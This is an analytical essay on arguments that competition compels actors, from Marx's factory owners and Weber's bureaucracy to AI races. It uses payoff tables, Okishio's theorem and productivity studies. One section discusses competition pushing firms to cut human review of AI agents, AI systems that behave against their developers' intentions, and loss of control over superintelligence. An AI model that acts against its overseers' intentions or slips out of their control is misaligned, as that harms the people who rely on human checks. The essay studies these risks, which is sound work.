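# The Argument That Competition Compels: From Marx to AI Risk

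## What a competitive-compulsion argument claims

A competitive-compulsion argument is an argument that rivalry makes each actor do something they would all prefer that nobody did. Rivals displace, conquer or exploit whoever abstains, so nobody abstains. Karl Marx argued this way about factory owners in the nineteenth century, and later writers applied similar reasoning to arms races, overgrazed pastures and the rise of the modern state. A common recent version is that competition will push firms and governments to hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not they think it wise.

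Suppose two lenders use software to decide loan applications, and each employs people to check the decisions before customers hear of them. Managers at both firms value these checks, which catch wrongful refusals and the occasional absurd loan. But the checks cost money and add a day to every application. If one lender drops them, it can offer cheaper loans and same-day answers, and customers will start to leave the other. Both sets of managers want to keep the checks, but each suspects the other will drop them first, and so has a reason to drop them now.

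Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The actors are rivals for something they cannot all have, such as customers, territory or a technological lead.
2. Restraint costs the actor who practises it and helps the rivals who do not.
3. The cost is large enough to threaten that actor's survival or standing.
4. Nobody can enforce an agreement under which they all hold back.
5. So all of them do what none of them wanted.

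Any of the premises can fail. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply the argument to AI companies but concede that restraint may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. A company that enters a market late can profit from the leader's research, and customers who can recognise a safer product may pay more for it. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalise those companies for their failures. Industries sometimes do part of the enforcement themselves. The American nuclear industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better record than the chemical industry's equivalent scheme, perhaps because a government regulator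 backs it with real sanctions.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the actors really would prefer mutual restraint. Outsiders can rarely check this, and a lender that wanted to sack its reviewers anyway has a reason to blame the competition. Even if the competitors sincerely prefer restraint, other people may be better off without it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which the companies would all like to end but which mostly benefits their customers.

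### The lenders' case as two different games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models that fit the lenders' situation. The numbers below represent how much a firm values each outcome, taking everything it cares about into account.

| What the lenders do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 3 each | 4 each |
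| One drops it alone | 4 for the firm that drops it, 1 for the other | 3 for the firm that drops it, 1 for the other |
| Both drop it | 2 each | 2 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting (here, dropping review) whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. If lender B keeps review, lender A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. B has the same payoffs, so both drop review and get 2 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had kept it. The name comes from a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), about two arrested robbers in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing whether or not the other confesses.

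In an assurance game, cooperating is best for a player who is confident that the other will cooperate too. Here A gets 4 if both firms keep review and only 3 if A alone drops it, perhaps because the bad loans that slip through cost more than the new customers bring in. But if B drops review, A still does better to drop it too. If both firms keep review or both drop it, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. Philosophers also call this game the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare.

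The difference matters once somebody tries to reassure the lenders. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep review. Askell and colleagues give the general rule that a lender should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating, given p, exceeds that of defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping review is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and dropping it is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Dropping it is worth 1 more at every value of p. Even if B's managers signed a pledge, opened their books and convinced A completely, A would still drop review, because when B keeps review, dropping it is worth 4 to A and keeping it is worth 3.

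In the assurance game, keeping review is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping it is therefore better when p is above one half. A credible pledge can now secure cooperation, since neither firm wants to break it while the other keeps it. How much trust the firms need depends on how badly a firm fares when it alone keeps review. If that outcome is bankruptcy, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold rises from one half to twelve thirteenths, or about 92%. The third premise matters because a threat to survival can prevent cooperation even between firms that both want it and mostly trust each other.

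The prisoner's dilemma needs a different remedy, one that changes the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for dropping review would work. Repetition can also work. Suppose the lenders face the same choice every year, and each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A lender that drops review first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year, so keeping review is the better choice if the chance of another round is more than 50%. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress in AI would weaken this protection by making the race more like a single round.

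Much of the disagreement about AI races is over one comparison in the table, whether an actor who abandons restraint alone ends up better or worse off than if everyone had kept it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a "trust dilemma", its term for an assurance game. The winner would risk war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each state should prefer not to build it if the other will not. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose to race or to pause. The stable outcome depends heavily on how much harm they think an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, relative to the gain from winning safely. If they rate the harm low, racing is the only stable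 outcome. If they rate it higher, the game becomes one of trust, and if they rate it higher still, both states find it rational to pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. It is more useful for identifying the source of the disagreement than for predicting what any government will do.

### Selection, anticipation and free riding

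Writers who say that competition "forces" a practice on people may have any of three mechanisms in mind.

Selection compels by eliminating firms that grow too slowly. If some lenders use human review and others don't, and those without it grow faster, they will in time make most of the loans. This can happen even if the managers never think about their rivals, and nobody has to be afraid or understand what is happening. For selection to work, the firms have to differ in the practice, the practice has to affect their growth, and it has to last, either because survivors stick to it or because others copy them. Competition must also be strong enough to remove the slower-growing firms, which it often isn't: a lender with loyal customers and large reserves can keep up an expensive practice for decades.

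The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionary games of this kind, in which players who earn more "reproduce" more rapidly. Suppose the hundred lenders meet in random pairs and earn the payoffs in the table. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, lenders without review always earn 1 more than lenders with it, and review dies out from any starting point. Under the assurance game payoffs, lenders that keep review outgrow the others once they make up more than half of the population. Selection can therefore preserve restraint or eliminate it, and an appeal to "survival of the fittest" doesn't show which will happen unless the payoffs are specified.

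Anticipation is compulsion by fear. One lender drops review because it cannot be sure that the other will keep it, and it may do so before losing any customers. The mechanism requires doubt about the rival's intentions, a serious loss for a competitor that holds back when its rival does not, and some delay in responding. If A could see at once that B had dropped review, and could follow the next morning, it would lose little by waiting. Between states this is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level.

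Free riding arises in a collective action problem, where each member of a group gains by not contributing to something that would benefit them all. It requires neither elimination nor fear. Suppose ten lenders each have 1 unit to spend on review, and every unit spent creates 3 units of public trust in automated lending, which all ten share equally. A lender that pays gets back only 0.3 from its own contribution. If all pay, each ends with 3. If none pays, each ends with 1. If nine pay, the one that doesn't ends with 3.7. Free riding requires that nobody can withhold the benefit from those who don't contribute, and that each member's share of the benefit from its own contribution is worth less than the contribution costs. The lenders don't have to be rivals, and their incentives would be the same if they worked in ten separate towns and had no customers in common. "Temptation" describes this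 better than "compulsion", since no lender risks ruin by paying its share. But free riding can still undo an agreement among rivals, because each would rather leave the work of policing it to the others.

### Why the argument about AI is about handing over decisions

AI risk is the prospect of serious harm from AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. It calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society as a whole. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Some writers also apply the word to social systems, so an economy may be more or less aligned. A system can be misaligned without malice. For example, lending software that has learned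 to avoid defaults might turn down everyone in certain neighbourhoods, and the human reviewer is the person placed to notice. Developers do not yet have a dependable way of training AI to pursue the goals they intend, so they lose real control if they give up that reviewer.

Delegation can cover the work, the checking, or the decisions about what to do and approve. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) trace all three at the companies building the most advanced AI in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They estimate from the companies' own disclosures that staff review less than 0.01% of the activity of internal AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. People still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

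Competition affects how much people delegate to AI because human review takes up a larger share of the total time as other work speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them spent on human review. Dropping review would save a tenth of the time. If AI then does the other 90 days' work in 9, the project takes 19 days, more than half of them spent on review, and dropping review would more than double the pace. Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that each step towards full automation makes keeping the remaining human steps a greater disadvantage, especially where a company expects an early lead to become permanent. Bengio and colleagues also warn that those who deploy AI may face pressure to cut back safeguards that are slow or expensive to develop. People could lose influence even if the systems never disobey anyone, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025)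 extends this possibility to the economy, culture and the state.

The disclosures are good evidence that companies have delegated extensively, but much weaker evidence that rivalry is the cause, since a company with no competitors would also rather finish in 9 days than in 19. A better test would be whether companies with closer rivals delegate faster. Pistillo and colleagues complain that the companies report sporadically and use different measures, which makes this hard for outsiders to check.

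### Three grades of intellectual descent

It is easy to find passages in old books that sound like today's worries about AI, but most of them don't prove that the books influenced those worries. It helps to grade each possible connection by the evidence for it.

The best evidence of borrowing is a citation of the earlier author. Garrett Hardin, who made the "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, attributed his story of herdsmen on a shared pasture to the nineteenth-century economist William Forster Lloyd. A citation can also show what the borrower changed. Askell and colleagues take their definition of a collective action problem from the philosopher Jon Elster, who had derived it from the economist Thomas Schelling. In Elster's version, each person gains by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues replace that phrase with "given what we expect others will do",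 so their definition covers the assurance game, which Elster's excluded.

A shared intermediary is a source that two authors both draw on, which can explain a similarity between them even if neither has read the other. Askell et al. and Roussel et al. both draw on a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which would help explain why both describe developers who skimp on safety when a rival is close behind.

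Similar arguments can also appear without any known contact between the people who made them. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa took up the same game around the same time, and the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions no exchange between him and the RAND pair. John Nash's 1950 dissertation also contains a game with this structure, but in his case there was contact, since Flood and Dresher discussed their ideas with him and printed some of his comments. Raiffa thought that economists had probably grasped the underlying point long before 1950. People can reach an idea this simple independently by watching competitors. A similarity between a passage in Marx and a memo from an AI company therefore counts only as a resemblance until someone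 finds a citation or a common source.

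## Marx: competition as an external law on the factory owner, 1847 to 1894

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that the overwork he had documented in Victorian factories did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". In his account, free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on every owner as "external coercive laws", so kind and callous owners end up running their factories in much the same way.

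By "laws" he meant the pressures that come from investing money to make more of it. The main one is the pressure to increase surplus-value, the difference between the value that workers add in a day and the wages they receive. An owner can increase it by making the working day longer or by making each hour's work more productive, and Marx thought that competition compelled owners to do both. In his chapter on accumulation, he wrote that competition also compels an owner to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it. Marx thought the owner therefore behaves like a miser, whatever his temperament, because he is one wheel in a "social mechanism".

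Marx thought these pressures come from a drive that already belongs to capital, and that competition passes it on to each owner. He compared the study of competition to astronomy, where the apparent motions of the planets make sense only to someone who knows their real motions. On this view, a monopolist would want long hours too, and competition only takes away an owner's freedom to settle for less. This fits awkwardly with the competitive-compulsion argument, in which the rivals would all prefer that nobody did what competition forces them to do. To make that argument, Marx needed owners who would have held back if they could.

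### The potters who asked for a law

In Marx's account of the dispute over working hours, a worker who needs six hours to produce the equivalent of his wages gives the owner three hours of surplus labour in a nine-hour day and six in a twelve-hour day. But overwork wears out the labour force on which all the owners depend, and Marx conceded that their common interest seemed to favour a normal working day. No single owner had much reason to act on that interest, because manufacturers could replace exhausted workers with recruits from the countryside and the workhouses. Marx likened the owners to speculators in a stock swindle, who all know the crash will come and each hope it will fall on a neighbour. The owners were free riding as well as competing, since one who spared his workers would bear the cost himself while the whole trade shared the benefit.

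In early 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" on child labour. They deplored the evils of the existing system, but said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent them. Marx quotes the petition in a footnote to his sentence about external coercive laws, and it is his best evidence for that claim. The potters were asking Parliament to restrict them as well as their competitors, which is more persuasive than a complaint about competition from a firm that wants to be left alone. Large firms might also have welcomed a limit on children's hours because it could have done more harm to their smaller competitors.

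Marx later added a case in which manufacturers did reach an agreement. When cotton became expensive, the mill-owners of Blackburn agreed to work shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. According to Marx, the richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to fund it. The agreement had failed to protect its weaker members even while it was in force, so they turned to the law for the same protection that the potters had wanted.

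Marx knew that other employers used competition as an excuse. In evidence to a government inquiry about a proposal to stop boys from working at night, E. F. Sanderson, of a Sheffield steel firm, said that men would cost more than boys and that the firm probably couldn't recover the difference by raising its prices. The managing director of Cammell's, another steel manufacturer, said that a ban would be "tantamount to stopping their works", although boys under 18 made up little more than 6% of the workforce. Marx treats this evidence with scorn, and replacing so few workers seems unlikely to have closed a large steelworks.

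There is also some evidence that long hours gained certain owners nothing. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the working day in his two large factories at Preston from twelve hours to eleven. Marx reports that after about a year Gardner was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers were earning as much as before. In the weaving department, where the machinery and the cloth had not changed, average weekly wages rose slightly, from 10s 1½d to 10s 3½d. The workers had worked more steadily. Most mill-owners had insisted that this was impossible. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector who generally sided with the workers, had agreed with the owners because he assumed that any intelligent owner would already have found the fastest safe speed for his machines. Ten years later he admitted that he had badly underestimated what machines and people could do.

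Gardner's result casts doubt on one premise of the argument, that restraint puts the actor who practises it at a disadvantage. The owners believed that the twelfth hour was keeping them in business, and decades of competition had not corrected that belief. The result doesn't show that hours could have fallen much further without loss, and his workers had to work harder to make up for the missing hour.

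### The innovator and the laggard

Marx explains more exactly how competition forces owners to mechanise. His example, in the chapter on relative surplus-value, uses old British money, in which a shilling (s) is 12 pence (d). A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day and is paid 5s. Each article uses 6d of materials and sells for 1s. The owner sells the day's articles for 12s, spends 6s on materials and 5s on wages, and keeps 1s.

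One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same time. To sell twice as many he has to undercut his competitors, so he charges 10d. He takes 20s, spends 12s on materials and 5s on wages, and keeps 3s. Marx does not work out what happens to an owner who keeps the old method, but we can calculate it from his figures if we assume that this owner matches the new price and still sells all 12 articles.

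| One worker's day | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials | Wage | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| Innovator, while others lag | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Laggard, at the innovator's price | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
| All use the new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |
| Laggard, after the rest have changed | 12 | 9d | 9s | 6s | 5s | −2s |

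An owner who keeps the old method loses 1s a day per worker, and 2s once the price has fallen to 9d. Marx calls this pressure, which forces the other owners to adopt the new method, a "coercive law of competition". Once they have all adopted it, the innovator loses his extra profit and again makes 1s a day per worker.

The price of 9d comes from Marx's theory that a product's value depends on the labour needed to make it. The new method halves the labour in each article, so labour's part of the price falls from 6d to 3d. Most economists now reject that theory, but the laggard's losses don't depend on it, because they follow from his costs and the price that somebody else can afford to charge. His losses also don't compel him to buy the new machine. At a price of 10d he could instead break even by cutting wages to 4s. Marx acknowledges that owners often did pay workers less than the value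 of their labour, though he sets the practice aside here. In a draft of the argument in *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx considers an innovator who pays above the average wage and still gains, because the wage has risen less than output. With the figures in the table, the innovator could pay 6s and keep 2s.

Marx did not claim to have discovered the mechanism. Where he states his law, a footnote quotes an anonymous 1720 pamphlet on the East India trade, whose author writes that if a neighbour can sell cheap by using little labour, "I must contrive to sell as cheap as he". The pamphlet also describes the "necessity and emulation" that each labour-saving invention produces in other people.

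Machines also gave owners a new reason to lengthen the working day. A machine loses value when someone builds a better or cheaper one, even if it is still in perfect order. Marx compares a machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years with one that runs 8 hours a day for fifteen. Both do the same amount of work, but the first pays for itself in half the time and leaves the owner less exposed to the next invention. An owner who fears being overtaken therefore has reason to run his machines day and night before any better ones exist. Competition compels him through the losses he anticipates, whereas it selects against the laggard in the table through actual losses.

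Marx had held the core of this view for twenty years. In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, a polemic he wrote in the first half of 1847, he criticised the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Proudhon had called competition essential to labour while admitting that it ruins "those whom it drags in its train" (as quoted by Marx). He wanted a higher principle that would keep the good side of competition and restrain the bad. Marx thought no such principle was available, because the two sides belonged to a single process.

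Marx described that process later the same year in lectures to German workers in Brussels, which a Cologne newspaper printed in 1849 as *Wage Labour and Capital*. However powerful an owner's new machines are, he says, competition will make everyone adopt them. The owner then has to supply many times as many goods for the same money, and find buyers for them, so "the old struggle must begin again". Marx calls this an industrial war in which the owners are generals who win by discharging their soldiers, the workers. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Friedrich Engels extend the idea from firms to countries, arguing that the bourgeoisie compels all nations to adopt its way of producing "on pain of extinction". The 1847 lectures don't explain where the innovator's temporary profit comes from, or give figures for how large it is.

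### Do the owners lose by mechanising?

Competition has compelled the laggard, but the table shows no obvious harm to the owners as a group. Each begins and ends with 1s, and their customers pay 9d for what used to cost a shilling. The owners may even gain if the cheaper articles are things that workers buy, such as shirts, because wages can then fall without making the workers any poorer. In another of Marx's examples, the wage drops from 5s to 3s and surplus-value rises from 1s to 3s.

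But each owner's outlay has risen. He used to spend 11s a day to make 1s, a return of 9.1%, and now spends 17s to make the same amount, a return of 5.9%. This is an early form of a much stronger claim in the third volume of *Capital*, that mechanisation which pays each owner lowers the rate of profit for them all. If that is right, owners are trapped, and Marx's account of mechanisation is a full competitive-compulsion argument. Marx never finished the volume. Borchardt explains in *The People's Marx* that Engels published it in 1894, after Marx's death, from drafts that were far from ready to publish.

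Let c be spending on machinery and materials, v spending on wages, and s surplus-value. The rate of profit is then s/(c + v). Marx held that only living labour produces surplus-value, so a firm that replaces workers with machines shrinks the source of its profit. If c, v and s are all 100, the rate is 50%. If c rises to 400 while v and s stay the same, it falls to 20%. Mechanisation also raises s relative to v, since each worker produces more, but this can offset the fall only up to a limit. Marx had already made this point in the first volume. If 24 workers each give one hour of surplus labour, they provide 24 hours in total, and two workers could match that only by each working a whole twelve-hour day for nothing.

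Marx says in the third volume of Capital that no owner would knowingly adopt a method that reduced his own rate of profit. An owner adopts a new method because for a while he can sell at a price above his new, lower costs. His competitors copy him, the price falls, and a lower rate of profit becomes general. Marx called this a tendency and listed forces that work against it, including cheaper machinery, longer hours and foreign trade.

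Nobuo Okishio, a mathematical economist at Kobe University, showed in *Technical Changes and the Rate of Profit* (1961) that the conclusion does not follow under assumptions that look much like Marx's own. He assumed that real wages stay constant, meaning that an hour's work always buys the same goods, that owners adopt a new method only if it lowers unit cost at current prices, and that competition then brings every industry to the same rate of profit. Okishio proved that this new general rate cannot be lower than the old one. It is higher if the innovation occurs in an industry whose products go, directly or indirectly, into the goods that workers buy, and unchanged if it occurs in a luxury trade.

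An economy that produces only corn shows why. Farmers use corn as seed and pay their workers in corn, so nobody has to worry about prices. The old method and a more capital-intensive new one each produce 100 bushels:

| Method | Seed | Workers | Profit rate at a wage of 1 bushel | Profit rate at a wage of 1.7 bushels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 20 | 25% (20 on an outlay of 80) | 6.4% (6 on 94) |
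| New | 66 | 10 | 31.6% (24 on 76) | 20.5% (17 on 83) |

At a wage of 1 bushel, farmers adopt the new method because producing 100 bushels costs 76 bushels instead of 80. Spending on seed rises from 3 times the wage bill to 6.6 times, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit necessarily rises too, because whoever uses the new method has more left over from each 100 bushels.

With many goods, the proof also has to allow for changing prices. If p is the list of prices, A the goods used up in making a unit of each product, l the labour it takes, b the goods that a unit of labour buys, and r the general rate of profit, then p = (1 + r)p(A + bl). Each price equals the cost of materials and labour plus the same percentage of profit. A method that cuts costs at the old prices makes one entry of p(A + bl) smaller. Prices then have to readjust, and Okishio showed that they can satisfy the equation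 again only if r is at least as high as before. In Marx's own example, owners selling at 9d would earn 5.9% while other trades earned 9.1%, so some would move their money elsewhere, and the price would settle at about 9¼d.

Some Marxists reply that real wages don't stay constant. In the corn economy, workers under the old method receive 20 of the 40 bushels left after replacing the seed. If they keep their half share under the new method, the wage rises to 1.7 bushels and the rate of profit drops from 25% to 20.5%. This could happen, and Okishio's theorem doesn't rule it out. But the higher wage causes the fall in profits. At a wage of 1.7 bushels, a farmer who went back to the old method would earn only 6.4%, so the owners have no reason to wish the new one had never appeared.

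Anwar Shaikh, in *Political Economy and Capitalism* (1978), defends the trap itself. His reply concerns machinery that lasts for years, which the original theorem leaves out. Suppose that a firm sells its output for 100, has running costs of 80 and has 100 tied up in plant. It earns 20%. A new method has running costs of 76 but needs a plant worth 150, so it earns only 16%. A firm that considered only current prices would reject it. Shaikh argues that firms in a price war must adopt it anyway, because the one with the lowest running costs can force the others out. If the price falls to 85, the old method earns 5% and the new one 6%, so the new method is now more profitable, though every firm earns less than before. John Roemer, in *Continuing Controversy on the Falling Rate of Profit* (1979), showed that Okishio's result survives the introduction of durable machinery as long as firms adopt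 only methods that raise their rate of profit at current prices. The two therefore disagree about whether firms follow that rule. Shaikh thinks a firm will accept a lower return for fear of what a cheaper producer could do to it, which brings his argument close to a prisoner's dilemma.

A third group of Marxists objects to how Okishio measures profit. Andrew Kliman, in *Reclaiming Marx's "Capital"* (2007), argues that the rate of profit should compare what a firm earns with the money it actually spent. Okishio values inputs and outputs at the same prices, but if rising productivity lowers prices during the year, a firm buys materials at January's prices and sells its products at December's lower ones. Its return on the original outlay can fall even when its physical output per unit of input has risen. This is a real loss for a firm with old debts, but a much smaller concern for a new firm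 that can buy its machines at today's prices.

I think Okishio's side has the stronger argument on the original question. Marx's stronger claim depends on rising wages, ruinous price wars or falling prices, and mechanisation alone doesn't guarantee any of them. This doesn't affect the milder claim of the first volume, that a factory owner who falls behind must adopt the new method or lose money.

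### How hard markets push in practice

The milder claim is also easier to test. If competition were as strict as in Marx's example, factories that make the same product should be about equally efficient, because the inefficient ones would have caught up or closed.

Plants in the same industry differ widely in productivity. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011). Within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets on average 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. In Marx's example, the innovator makes 24 articles for 17 shillings and the laggard makes 12 for 11 shillings. That advantage is only about 1.3 to 1, yet it was enough to put the laggard out of business. Real plants typically keep roughly 60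 to 80% of their advantage or handicap from one year to the next.

Part of the productivity gap is probably due to how output is measured. Statisticians usually measure it by sales value, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive even if its methods are ordinary. But a good part of the gap reflects weak competition. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which is much the same everywhere and too heavy and perishable to travel far, so each American locality is almost a separate market. He found higher average productivity and fewer very inefficient plants where construction is dense and builders have many suppliers within reach. A poor plant can survive where customers have little choice. This fits Marx's mechanism well, but it means that the strength of the coercive law depends on how much competition a plant faces.

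Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied what happens when competition suddenly becomes tougher. They followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007, as imports from China grew rapidly, and compared industries where China's share of imports rose a lot with those where it rose little. A 10-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with about 3.2% more patents, 3.6% more computers per worker and 2.6% higher productivity.

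This correlation could mislead, since Chinese exporters might have chosen industries that were already changing. The economists therefore used the European Union's quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, which the EU removed in stages after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas had been much tighter on some products than on others, for reasons dating back decades, so their removal exposed some firms to far more new competition than others. The more exposed firms upgraded their technology more. About half of the overall effect came from changes inside firms, and about half came from selection, as jobs moved to firms that were already more advanced.

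They estimate that Chinese competition accounted for 14% of the technological upgrading in Europe between 2000 and 2007. That is a lot for a single cause, but the other 86% had other causes, even though European manufacturers faced one of the largest competitive shocks in modern history.

Even the 14% may be too high. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau reanalysed the data in a 2021 comment and found that the result for patents did not survive reasonable changes in method. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, found the opposite effect in the United States, where firms more exposed to Chinese imports produced fewer patents and spent less on research. A firm that is losing sales has less money to invest and less reason to expect the investment to pay off. Marx's laggard, who loses 2s a day on every worker, needs a new machine more than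 anyone else in the trade, but he may also find it hardest to borrow the money for one.

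## Weber, Ellul and Winner: rationalization and autonomous technology, 1905 to 2000

Marx's laggard needed a machine that he might not be able to afford. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1905) described how one merchant could ruin his competitors without new machinery. He asked his readers to imagine the "putter-outs" of the mid-nineteenth century, merchants who bought cloth that peasants had woven at home. Such a merchant worked perhaps five or six hours a day, paid the customary price and waited for customers to come to his warehouse. He got on well with his competitors and spent a long time at the tavern each day. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went out into the country, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them closely. He visited his customers every year, adapted the cloth to their wishes and sold it cheaply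 in large quantities. The other merchants had to copy him or close. Weber knew of several cases in which this upheaval began with a few thousand in capital borrowed from relatives.

The old merchants are a good example of competition compelling people, since they would all have preferred to keep their leisurely trade but couldn't. The argument fits the newcomer badly because he made his fortune from the change. Weber combined several cases that he doesn't name into this scene, so it explains how competition can compel people but doesn't show how often this happened.

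Weber thought the same pressure now applied to everyone. The capitalist economy, he wrote, is an "immense cosmos" that each person enters at birth and cannot alter alone. A manufacturer who defies its norms for long will go out of business, and a worker who cannot adapt to them will lose his job. This is selection, but Weber added that selection explains only how a way of life spreads. Whole groups must already live that way before competition can favour them, and the putter-outs had traded side by side for a long time without forcing each other to do anything.

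He also did not think that higher pay would reliably produce the new attitude. One of his examples is a farm worker who earned 1 mark an acre and mowed 2½ acres a day. When his employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks, he could have mowed 3 acres and earned 3¾ marks. Instead he mowed 2 acres, earned the same 2½ marks and had more time to himself.

Weber traced the new attitude to Puritanism, which treated steady work in a "calling" as a religious duty. He noted that people complained about calculating profit-seekers in New England as early as 1632, before the region had much capitalism. Later evidence for the religious explanation is mixed at best. Davide Cantoni's *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015) compared the growth of 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found no effect of Protestantism. If Weber was wrong about the Puritans, the new way of doing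 business could still have spread through competition, but its origin would need a different explanation.

### A shell as hard as steel

At the end of the book, Weber says that capitalism no longer needs religious support because it now rests on "mechanical foundations". He writes, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century Puritan minister, had said that concern for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber says that fate has turned the cloak into an "iron cage", as the American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated the phrase.

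Parsons introduced the "iron cage" as a translation of Weber's phrase *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, in which *Gehäuse* means a casing or housing. In *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, Baehr (2001) prefers the literal translation, partly because a cage confines a person without changing him, whereas a creature grows to fit its shell. The shell suits Weber's argument better. He thought that capitalism trains the people it needs as well as eliminating the others, and that a businessman who had lost his faith would keep working because constant work had become a necessary part of his life.

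Marx and Weber both thought that the system compelled owners whatever their personal wishes. Marx traced this compulsion to capital's drive for surplus-value and expected it to end when private ownership did, but Weber thought it would continue. In a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, included in *Political Writings*, Weber accepts Marx's observation that factory workers do not own the tools they use. But he points out that soldiers do not own their weapons either, nor scientists their laboratories. He argues that if the state took over every business, clerks and workers would still depend on whoever controlled the equipment they used.

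Weber thought workers might even be worse off without private capitalism. He argued that workers in Prussia's state-run mines and railways were less free than those in large private firms, because they could not appeal to any authority with an interest in opposing their employer. Private and public bureaucracies kept each other in check. If private capitalism disappeared, the two would merge into one hierarchy, which Weber compared to ancient Egypt. He had made the same comparison in a debate in Vienna in 1909, where he complained that modern business turned each worker into "a small cog" whose only ambition was to become a bigger one. In this account, rivalry gives people some protection from domination, and ending it would remove that protection without freeing them from the shell.

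The remaining compulsion would come from dependence on trained officials. Once they organise the supply of basic necessities, Weber argued, nobody can do without them, and their power becomes unbreakable. He claimed that no fully dominant bureaucracy in recorded history had disappeared except along with the entire culture that supported it. That is a strong claim to base on a handful of ancient empires, which he himself thought only partly bureaucratic.

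### Why salaried officials displaced amateurs

Weber used "bureaucracy" to mean administration by full-time, trained and salaried officials who work in a hierarchy, follow general rules and keep written files. He had large companies in mind as much as governments. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he wrote that the decisive reason for bureaucracy's advance was its "purely technical superiority" over other forms of organisation. He compared this to the advantage of machines over production by hand.

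One alternative was government by notables, local men of standing who did public business unpaid in their spare time. They worked slowly and irregularly, and their delays and mistakes caused losses for other people, so they were less cheap than they looked. Committees of equals had to bargain over every conflict of opinion or interest. A hierarchy of officials could act faster and more predictably, which mattered a great deal to businesses that made long-term investments and needed to know how a court or tax office would treat them.

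Competition is part of this explanation. Weber says that the telegraph and the press forced companies to react more quickly to events, and that companies demanded the same speed from the state. In the 1918 essay he adds that discipline among officials matters most to organisations whose survival depends on a struggle, whether in the market, at elections or in war. But bureaucracy can also arise without competition. In Weber's account, Egypt's rulers first needed a large staff of scribes to regulate the waters of the Nile.

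Weber's own examples suggest that the superiority of bureaucracy was often too small to determine which states succeeded. Rome, Venice and England all built overseas empires under the rule of notables. Modern capitalism also began outside the model bureaucracies. England, its leading early case, drew its judges from practising advocates and left much of its local government to gentlemen. Weber also conceded that officials who follow general rules may handle an unusual case badly. A more bureaucratic organisation may never eliminate its rivals, or may take centuries to do so.

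### How organizations grow alike without competing

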